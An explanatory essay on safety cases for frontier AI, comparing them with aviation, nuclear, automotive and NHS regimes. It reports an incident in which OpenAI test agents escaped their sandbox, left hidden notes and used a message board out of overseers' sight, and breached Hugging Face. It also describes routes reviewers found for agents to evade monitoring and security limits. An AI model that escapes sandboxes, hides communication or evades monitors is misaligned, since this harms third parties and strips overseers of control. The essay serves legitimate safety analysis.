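OpenAI had described part of this threat in advance. In its 2025 framework, it warned that models with strong cyber abilities might bypass sandboxing or monitoring if they could also act alone for long periods. It described the resulting harm as damage to its own ability to track and reduce other risks, and did not mention harm to third parties at that point. It tied the matching safeguards against misaligned models to "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether a batch of tests counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong commentary from the time, also tied the safeguards to such deployment, but with the qualifier "probably".

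OpenAI's newer framework, from May 2026, came closer. It included a model's evasion of its developer's controls under loss of control, though it described most of the risk tiers in that category as exploratory. It set the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Stolen credentials and a limited amount of private data fall well below that threshold.

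The incident also didn't fit into a single risk category. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A developer that assesses cyber risk and loss of control separately can miss a case that involves both. An STPA would have started from the loss (damage to someone else's systems), regardless of its cause.

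Nearly every accident looks obvious afterwards, so hazard lists written beforehand are better evidence of whether a hazard analysis would have included a model reaching systems outside a test in which it practised hacking. Two such lists come close to what happened. In April 2026, DeepMind's reviewers described a model escaping from a badly isolated test. In 2025, Mylius described an agent hiding notes in files it was allowed to edit, which resembles OpenAI's finding that the agents' unauthorised communication often began when one of them left a note for itself and others came across it.

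Neither was an exact prediction. The reviewers' scenario depended on a mistake in setting up the test, whereas OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents escaped through unknown flaws. Mylius considered one agent outlasting a memory wipe, not many agents cooperating. He also excluded testing before deployment from his study, so his analysis would not have covered the incident. Systematic methods also have blind spots, including whatever the analyst leaves outside the system's boundary.

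Although no method could have listed the unknown flaws, a systematic hazard analysis could have led someone to ask what would happen if the isolation failed for any reason, and who would notice. In STPA terms, the command "stop the evaluation" came too late. OpenAI monitored the models' reasoning on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It also ran the evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products, to learn what the models could do. One team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Analysts look for this kind of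 missing feedback when they draw a control diagram.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it used the investigation's findings to improve that monitoring, so the estimate may overstate how good its monitoring was in July.

Even a complete hazard log might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI built the sandbox because it knew that models might reach things they shouldn't. An engineer could have entered the hazard, written "isolated and tested" beside it, and given it a low probability. The entry would have helped only if someone had asked for a second, independent control and the company had agreed to pay for it. That decision seems easy now, since OpenAI was already using suitable monitors elsewhere, but in June it would have meant spending money and computing power to guard against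 the failure of a sandbox that had passed its tests.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such evaluations. According to Help Net Security, it also plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* so that its safeguards work together across training and deployment and take more account of the environments in which models run. The plan resembles STPA in considering a model's surroundings, but as reported it concerns safeguards and doesn't include a procedure for finding hazards.

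## Whether a general-purpose model can have a defined operating context

A hazard analysis covers only the system and setting that analysts define. They routinely define both for a chlorine tank, but the developer of a general-purpose model sells it to people who may not yet have decided how to use it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess the "general" safety of such a model, because safety depends on context and assessing it without a specified context would be intractable.

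Some safety engineers compare AI with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle, because the requirements and the tolerable risk depend on where the vehicle will operate. Similarly, they argue, a model's score on a set of puzzles does not indicate how a military command system built on that model will perform.

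The comparison with aircraft also gives AI developers some support. A type certificate covers every aircraft built to a design, whichever airline buys it and wherever it flies, provided the crew stays within limits such as weight and speed. So an operating context can be very broad, as long as it has limits and someone can tell when the aircraft has exceeded them.

A simpler version of the objection compares a language model to a metal rod. Engineers can rate a rod for a certain load over a certain time and temperature range, and a rod that passes for one application may fail for another. On this argument, if nobody has specified what a language model must not do, or where people must not use it, no test could show that it is unsafe, so calling it safe has no meaning either.

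That goes too far. A missing specification limits what people can justifiably claim about the rod, but it doesn't change the rod's strength. People also agree on some failures without a specification, since a system that killed most life on Earth would be unsafe by anyone's definition. And if skilled testers try to make a model do something dangerous and can't, they have learned something. These replies don't refute the narrower argument that nobody can claim a model is safe in some respect without saying what would make it unsafe in that respect.

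The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that a safety case might show that a general-purpose system is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". This claim has a definite meaning once the developer has listed those outcomes, but it is extremely hard to support because the evidence has to hold in every realistic setting.

### The operating limits of a self-driving car

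Makers of self-driving cars state an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to operate, because they can't list everything that might happen on a road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in service and use what it learns to refine its list of hazards.

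A UN forum adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The European Commission includes the operating domain in its definitions, defining "automated valet parking" as parking by an automated vehicle within such a domain.

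The permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes-Benz shows how specific an operating context can be (California DMV, 2023). The company's Drive Pilot system may drive only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. The permit excludes city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Owners must watch a video about the system before Mercedes will activate it, and a driver must stay behind the wheel to take over when alerted.

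Slow highway traffic in daylight still contains more situations than anyone could list, so Mercedes can test only a sample of them. But most of the domain's limits concern things a car can measure, such as its speed, the light and its position on a map, and a driver can take over when the car reaches a limit.

### A model offered through a programming interface

Many developers offer their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The table is an attempt at a context statement for an invented model offered this way. It follows the items that Buhl and colleagues want in the scope of a safety case, including the safeguards, means of access, excluded uses and period of validity.

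| Item | What the developer could write | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version of the model, with its safety training and misuse filter | Customers add their own instructions, documents and tools |
| Users | Adults with a verified account | A customer's product may serve children whom the developer never sees |
| Uses | Any lawful use except medical diagnosis and the control of machinery | A list of symptoms may come from a novelist or from a clinic's software |
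| Surroundings | The model receives text and returns text | The customer's software may carry out whatever the text says |
| Period | One year, or until the model or filter changes | Better scaffolding can make the model more capable sooner |
| At the limit | The filter blocks the request, and staff may close the account | The filter sees the request but not what happens to the answer |

The entry on uses is the weakest. Drive Pilot can detect that it has left the highway, but a model often can't detect from a list of symptoms whether it is being used for diagnosis. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case may need to explain how the developer will prevent excluded uses. Without that explanation, the exclusion shifts blame to the customer without reducing the hazard.

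The description of the system is nearly as weak. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and how people use the model affect it so much that nobody can assess its safety without considering them. The developer has described one component, and each customer builds a different system around it.

AI researchers can define a narrow context when they control the setting. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) limits its tests to adults in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It warns that a good result does not automatically extend to therapy, education or financial advice. But a developer whose model passes such a test then sells it to companies that offer all of these services.

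### A coding agent inside a company

Barrett, who had led the review of DeepMind's safety case, worked through an easier example with Bloomfield and four other co-authors in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product software.

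The team first considered letting the whole company use Gemini, and found doubts about the safety case that it could not resolve. It then restricted the agent to product development and wrote a much more definite context statement:

- Inside the boundary are the model as RobotCorp has configured it, its scaffolding and permissions, the monitoring of its code and of any attacks on other company systems, and changes to the robots that limit the damage from bad code.
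- Outside the boundary, but still relied on, are the model as Google supplies it, the internet, the rest of the company and the law.
- The claim lasts three months. If RobotCorp moves to a newer Gemini, it must revalidate the system before the agent may again add code to the shared codebase.

This operating context is far more precise than DeepMind's "internal deployment", for which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no published model of the system. RobotCorp knows its staff, can restrict the agent's permissions and can refuse an update.

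The agent's use and effects can still extend beyond the stated context. Its code leaves the company inside robots, and the team considered code in products already shipped a challenge to its plan for taking affected systems down. RobotCorp bars its safety and cybersecurity staff from using the agent, but may not notice if they use it anyway. Working with the agent may also change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. The team rated this doubt as serious and did not think more evidence could settle it.

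The internet is the most troubling item outside the boundary. After the Hugging Face break-in, RobotCorp can't assume that an agent will stay where engineers put it, as an ordinary component does. Barrett and colleagues note that if an AI system can break out of its sandbox, its interaction with its surroundings becomes "potentially unbounded".

The team eventually changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence for a later decision. This is a good result for the method, because writing down the context showed the team what it could not yet justify. But RobotCorp is fictional and the team had little evidence that its new controls would work, so nobody knows whether a real company could complete the case.

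### Context as access, or one case per deployment

Buhl and colleagues use "operational context" broadly, to mean mainly who can access the model and how. The context need not specify a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues similarly ask developers to describe all the AI systems and supporting infrastructure they want to deploy. Developers must then justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the model or that companies allowed to fine-tune it will follow the terms of service.

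This approach relies on things the developer can observe and change, such as accounts, tools and filters. It works fairly well against deliberate misuse, since an attacker needs access, but it does little about honest mistakes, because a hospital and a novelist may have the same kind of account.

A signed contract is also not enough to support the assumption that customers will obey the terms of service. Suppose, for example, that 5,000 companies are allowed to fine-tune a model and 99.9% of them obey the terms. The other five don't, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer therefore needs safeguards that still work when a customer breaks the rules.

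The alternative is a separate safety case for each deployment. Khlaaf and Myers West want assessments of specific uses and contexts, and Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases for more capable models may need to be limited to particular applications. A hospital can say which patients and staff its system serves and what happens when the system fails, so its safety case can fully answer the objection that the operating context is undefined.

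Many customers have neither the staff nor the information to do this. Barrett and colleagues call it a major structural problem that millions of organisations may build on a model while its developer gives them no safety case for the component. Even a perfect safety case for each product would miss someone who splits a harmful project between several companies' products so that each handles only a harmless part.

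### The safety element out of context

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, a supplier can develop a part, such as a microcontroller or communications software, without knowing which car it will go into. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how the work is divided.

The supplier makes assumptions about what the car will require of the part and about the part's surroundings. It builds the part to meet those requirements, writes a safety case for it, and lists the assumptions in a safety manual. The company that installs the part, called the integrator, must check that the assumed requirements match its own and that every assumption holds in its car. If an assumption doesn't hold, the integrator must add protection or choose another part. ZVEI warns that companies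 can easily overlook this work when they consider using such a part.

The chip supplier Microchip states in *Abbreviations and Definitions* that the integrator must verify and fulfil all assumptions of use. So a part can have a safety case even when its vehicle is unknown, but the supplier never claims that the part is safe in general.

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. They tried to use DeepMind's safety case as the component case for RobotCorp and found three obstacles. DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get when they buy the model. Its threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers read as more than $1 billion, was far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted losses below $10 million. The argument also had unresolved defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply conditions of use, descriptions of how the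 model can fail or be attacked, and test results for an identified version.

These documents would help any careful customer, but a language model is an awkward component. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the supplier should verify a part in every configuration or justify the gaps. A part with 20 on-off settings has about a million configurations, which a computer can work through. If a model's instructions were only ten words long, chosen from 10,000 words, there would be 10⁴⁰ possibilities, too many to test, so nearly all of the assurance would have to come from justifying the gaps.

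Unused functions are another difficulty. ISO 26262 accepts a part with functions the car doesn't need if the integrator can make sure they stay inactive, for instance by checking that the software never calls them. RobotCorp doesn't need its coding agent to know chemistry, but it can't switch that knowledge off separately, and requests for code and for chemistry arrive through the same text channel.

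A related standard, ISO 21448, may suit AI better because it deals with hazards caused by a system's performance limits, not by faults. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a car's path. The supplier records the conditions under which the software performs badly, and the carmaker checks whether they matter in the whole vehicle. An AI developer could likewise report that its model handles Arabic poorly or stops following instructions in long conversations, and an integrator could act on that list even though it would be incomplete.

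The arrangement also needs someone to check the integrator. A carmaker has to get its vehicles approved, but a firm that adds a chatbot to its website may not need anyone's approval. It may also have bought the chatbot from another firm that never passed on the developer's manual. Developers could require customers to show that they meet the assumptions before getting access, and audit a sample of them, but a developer that earns money from each customer has a financial incentive not to turn many away. For dangerous uses, an outside body would have to do the checking.

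### Catastrophic harms and open weights

Developers can also limit the claim to a few harms that would be unacceptable anywhere. The MLCommons benchmark has a narrow context, but it supports this idea with the observation that almost no use would justify a model providing child abuse material. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) goes further and sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of one large-scale harm above a threshold.

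A claim of this kind answers the objection about the metal rod because it specifies the failure. It is also honest if the developer keeps to its wording. A hospital learns nothing about drug doses from the claim "This model adds little to the risk of a biological attack", and a developer who shortens it to "this model is safe" has made a different claim. The operating context still matters because the safeguards depend on it. The example allows time for a developer to notice a growing risk and change the deployment, and arbitrarily sets that time at one month. The developer can make that change only while it still controls the deployment.

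A developer gives up that control when it openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model without the filter, retrain it or connect it to any tool. The assumptions in *Safety Cases* about secure weights and obedient customers no longer apply, and if the operating context is defined by who has access, it includes everyone.

Open release does have one advantage for a careful integrator. A hospital that downloads a model knows which version it has, and no supplier can change it. The hospital can test that version in its own system and write a safety case for that system. A safety manual from the developer would be as useful to the hospital as to a paying customer.

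But someone planning an attack won't follow the developer's instructions. The developer of an open model would have to show that nobody could use it to cause catastrophic harm, whatever tools or further training they added, for as long as copies exist. This is close to the claim about "any realistic setting", and the developer must get it right before release because it can't recall the copies. The claim is plausible for a model far too weak to help an attacker. For a model near the danger threshold, the safety margin would have to allow for years of improvements by other people.

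## Who is competent to write, check and sign a safety case

A developer that can't recall a model has to get its safety case right before release. Whether it succeeds depends on who writes the case, who checks it, and who is accountable if it is wrong. Established industries have rules about these roles, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own.

### Three British regimes

In British defence, the contractor writes the safety case and needs competent staff for the safety work. A Duty Holder on the military side accepts the remaining risk. Prosecutors can't charge the Ministry of Defence under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, because it is a Crown body, but they can charge the individuals who work for it. If the ministry appoints an Independent Safety Auditor, the auditor's findings go to the ministry, which can refuse the equipment as the customer.

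A civil nuclear operator needs a site licence. The standard licence conditions require it to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and to allow only "suitably qualified and experienced" people to do work that could affect safety. Operators judge this role by role, so an expert on pressure vessels may not be qualified to assess the software that controls them. Operators also have their own independent assessors outside the project team. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can then examine the case and withhold permission. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence, and the operator must pay for nuclear damage, up to a cap, even if it was not at fault.

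The National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the hospital or other body that uses it. Each organisation must have a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, who approves its safety case. A doctor or nurse who approves one carelessly may have to answer to a professional regulator as well as an employer. But the officer who approves the manufacturer's safety case may work for the manufacturer, and neither standard requires an outside assessor, although the hospital's own safety case provides a second check.

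Engineers therefore demand more independence when an accident could do more harm. Under IEC 61508, a separate person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but a separate organisation is needed if an accident could kill very many people. AI developers who write about catastrophes with thousands of deaths would need the latter. Even that doesn't guarantee safety, since an outside adviser had supported the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006.

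### How AI companies approve their own work

Anthropic puts names on its sabotage reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors, including Holden Karnofsky, and two colleagues who wrote an internal review. This is good practice because readers know whom to question.

Approval is a separate step. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. They inform the board and a trust that elects some of the directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group and makes the decision, which a board committee can reverse. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigns the review to internal bodies such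 as its AGI Safety Council.

All three companies separate writing from approving, at least on paper, and a board committee that can reverse a release has real power. In-house review is also normal in the nuclear industry. But a nuclear operator's reviewers have the backing of a regulator, which approvers at an AI company usually lack.

The three policies also set no professional qualification for the people who approve a release. Those people may be highly competent, but outsiders have no way to check if the company has published no criteria. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to be able to explain why it considers someone competent for a role.

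The penalties for a bad document are light. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The company pays the fine rather than the person who approved the statement, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A sincere but badly argued safety report would therefore probably not lead to a fine under that provision, though someone harmed by the model might still win a civil suit.

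### David Robinson's resignation

The best evidence on who does this work at OpenAI comes from David Robinson, who resigned and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In passages that thezvi quotes, Robinson says he oversaw the company's safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He says that in three and a half years there, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to draw on that expertise and to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

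The person in charge of the safety reports would probably have known if safety engineers were helping to write them. He is less reliable about the rest of the company, since he could speak only for the people he had met. Before he arrived, OpenAI had used a safety engineer, Khlaaf, to lead the safety evaluation of Codex. So the company knew where to find this expertise, but doesn't seem to have made it a permanent part of the work.

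Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" in a comment that thezvi also quotes. He thinks the practices of a year earlier worked for the models of 2025 but can no longer prevent serious incidents. OpenAI officially replied, in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it was working more with external evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring, and holding models back when necessary. These measures are relevant, but they don't address Robinson's point about whom the company employs.

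Hiring engineers would not satisfy Robinson either, because he mainly blames a culture that, in a line Mint quotes, begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". A safety engineer at a company with that culture might write a better report and still have no say over the launch date.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done the most detailed outside reviews of an AI company's safety arguments. In the first, in October 2025, METR read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. One assumption was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. If it had, staff checking that reasoning for signs of bad intent could miss them.

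Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside check is supposed to produce corrections like this one. The reviewers also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading, but had managed only one interview by the time they published. It revealed no substantial inconsistency, but one volunteer's account is not enough to confirm the company's answers. The reviewers also could not verify some figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into the new model.

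METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. The reviewers were uncertain about one of the four claims Anthropic relied on, that the model could hardly have hidden bad aims from the company's tests. They expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial.

They also disliked the main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up may have pressured them. Defence contractors may use expert judgement too, but an auditor would want to see the original answers and the reasons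 for each change.

The reviewers added that they were more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist at release. The review could not have informed the decision to launch either, because it began on 11 February, after the model went on sale.

A third review, by METR (2026), was harsher about the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI taking over research and development. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". They accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including their own tests of the model. They would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

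Anthropic deserves credit for inviting a review that reached this verdict. But the review came out in May, about three months after the launch, and the reviewers could not make the company do anything. If an assessor told the nuclear regulator that a safety case did not support its conclusion, the regulator could refuse permission until the operator fixed the case.

### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

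After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, into its offices to investigate what the agents had done. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, gave them a few days on site, and limited the investigation to one week of an incident that lasted about two months. OpenAI did let them return for more data when the first visit proved too short.

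There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used AI models similar to those under investigation to analyse it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. Assessors in other fields don't usually have to rely on the kind of system they are assessing to interpret the evidence.

A separate pilot, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of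 its actions out of the monitoring system, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get past security limits and use all of a person's permissions.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds an estimate that a safety case would need. Only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring at all. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the monitor catches 95% of the bad actions it sees. If it sees 80% of the traffic, and bad actions are equally common in the rest, it catches:

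0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

About a quarter of the bad actions would go unnoticed, even though the monitor itself looks excellent. That share could be higher if agents learned which traffic nobody monitored.

OpenAI was already extending the system during the pilot, and later said it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually used. The evaluators have not checked those repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it removed.

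### Which checks are independent

Secrecy alone doesn't make a review less independent. A defence auditor's report may never become public, but it goes to the ministry, which has its own reasons to reject an unsafe product. The full report on OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, went to OpenAI. An engineer mainly needs to know who chose the assessor, who could restrict the work, and whether anyone outside the developer could act on a bad result.

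METR came closest to meeting this standard in a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and none had the right to approve the published report. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but not ones that could withstand a serious effort to remove them.

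The companies could still redact their own confidential information, or leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor very relevant. Few assessors are so open about this kind of pressure, but independence is meant to remove it.

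| Check | What the developer controlled | Engineer's test of independence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic | The invitation, the evidence and a general veto over publication | Separate organisation, but not free to report |
| METR's assessment of four companies | Participation and redactions | Closest, but any company could withdraw |
| Hugging Face investigation | Terms, scope and time on site | Fails on scope |
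| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring | Access and redactions | Fails as a check for outsiders, though useful to OpenAI |

None of these reviewers could stop a release or require a fix, so none of their checks fully meets the standard for a system that could kill very many people.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access similar to that of its employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Better access would solve some of the problems METR had in 2025, when it could interview only one person. Access alone would not make evaluators independent, and it might make them less so if they came to depend on the company for office space and future contracts. Nuclear inspectors also spend long periods on site, but they work for the regulator.

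State laws could provide what a voluntary arrangement can't. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced in September that OpenAI supported four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. Two of them deal with outside assessment. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI also supported Illinois's SB 315, which makes annual independent audits compulsory from 2028.

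A compulsory audit prevents developers from quietly opting out, which is a large improvement. Whether it would satisfy an engineer depends on details such as who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad report. A developer that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one still has some control over the result. An audit could also be too narrow if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A register shows who claims to do the work, but not whether they can do it. Lehane would prefer federal rules, partly to set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications.

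### Whether the person who signs understands the case

A safety case used to be fairly good evidence that somebody understood the system, because people had to understand it to write the case. An AI model can now draft a coherent argument in minutes, so a safety case may no longer be good evidence of that understanding. In their August 2026 study of the fictional RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever makes the decision should also have to show that they understand it.

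The decision-maker would write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case about his or her own knowledge. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than another. The decision-maker must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing this by having the decision-maker retell part of a diagram in plain words, defend the case without help from an AI system, or look for the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

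The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything. The statement separates what they understand directly from what they take on trust, and gives reasons for that trust. It also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. For example, an executive who can't follow the statistics behind a monitoring test may rely on a specialist if she can explain why the specialist is trustworthy and what would happen if the result were wrong. If she can explain neither and the release depends on the test, she should get help or refuse to sign.

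Testing executives in this way would fill a gap in the AI companies' policies, which specify who decides but not what that person has to know. It would also have been useful in the survey of Anthropic's staff, because an executive who had to challenge the evidence might have asked why five people changed their minds. However, Barrett and colleagues did not try their tests on anyone, so nobody knows whether executives who pass would make better decisions or would just learn to pass. The answers would also have to be marked by independent assessors, which the field lacks.

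### Whether safety engineers could do the work

AI developers can reasonably reply that there is no qualified profession to hire from. No established qualification covers frontier AI safety cases, and a career in nuclear safety doesn't teach an engineer how language models behave. METR found the mistake about training pressure because its staff knew that a model could learn to hide its reasoning. An assessor whose experience was all with reactors might not have thought to check for that.

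Robinson's view partly supports the developers. He said on Ezra Klein's podcast that alignment is a science problem and not an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it. His essay asks for new science as well as outside expertise. thezvi argues that even the safety culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligent systems.

But the older regimes don't expect one person to know everything. An NHS Clinical Safety Officer is a clinician who has learned risk management, and the nuclear industry judges competence for each role. An AI company could likewise train machine learning researchers in hazard analysis and put them on a team with people who have written safety cases before. A mixed team of this kind reviewed DeepMind's safety case.

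A law can't yet require a licence because there is no profession to license. A company can still publish what each author, reviewer and approver needs to know, and who fills each role. A harder problem is that nobody may be able to verify some claims about a model's aims. A competent assessor would then have to report that the evidence is inadequate, as METR did in May 2026, and somebody outside the company would need the authority to delay the release.

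## How safety cases have fared in their own industries and in new ones

Safety engineers judge AI developers by the practice of nuclear power, aviation and defence, but those industries have produced bad safety cases too. The most notorious came from British defence, whose definition of a safety case AI researchers often quote. Several other fields borrowed the method before AI companies did, and their experience helps show which parts of it can safely be changed.

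### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it may both have been working as designed, in which case an engineer who looked only for broken parts would have missed the danger.

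The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of its errors:

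- Its authors claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire began. The compartment had neither.
- They wrote that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. In fact crews used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning.
- They relied on insulation to keep the pipe's surface cooler, but the insulation had gaps and some stretches of pipe had none.
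- They estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. By 2006, aircraft on operations had about one such leak a fortnight.

If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year (an invented figure), the last estimate, one leak in a million hours, would mean one leak a century. The actual rate of one a fortnight is 26 a year, or 2,600 times as many. Even if the estimate applied to each coupling separately, and every aircraft had several hundred couplings, it would still be several times too low. Any mechanic who worked on the aircraft could have corrected it, but hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew that the safety case existed.

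BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately kept these numbers from its customer at the handover meetings. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

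On paper, the Nimrod safety case had much of what engineers find missing from AI safety cases: a list of hazards, a known aircraft with a known job, and an adviser from another company. These didn't help because nobody did the thinking they are meant to prompt. Still, the log listed the fatal hazard as unresolved, so one attentive reader could have asked about it before the aircraft took off. Readers don't get that chance when a document covers only the scenarios its writers chose to test.

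Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But a long record is good evidence only for the conditions it covers, and the Nimrod's had changed. BAE fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF began to fly the ageing aircraft harder in the late 1990s. Anthropic's argument from the uneventful use of an earlier model is open to the same objection.

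The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE may be right about the exact source of the fuel, but the statement about fire suppression was false wherever the fuel came from.

### Kelly's traps and the habit of paper safety

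Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation, had described most of these failings before the review appeared. *Are Safety Cases Working?*, his short article of January 2008, warned of seven traps in safety cases generally. Each has a fairly close parallel in the Nimrod story.

| Kelly's trap | What goes wrong | Parallel in the Nimrod safety case |
|---|---|---|
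| Apologetic safety case | Engineers start after the design is final, and make excuses for faults that would cost too much to fix | Work began about 30 years after the aircraft entered service |
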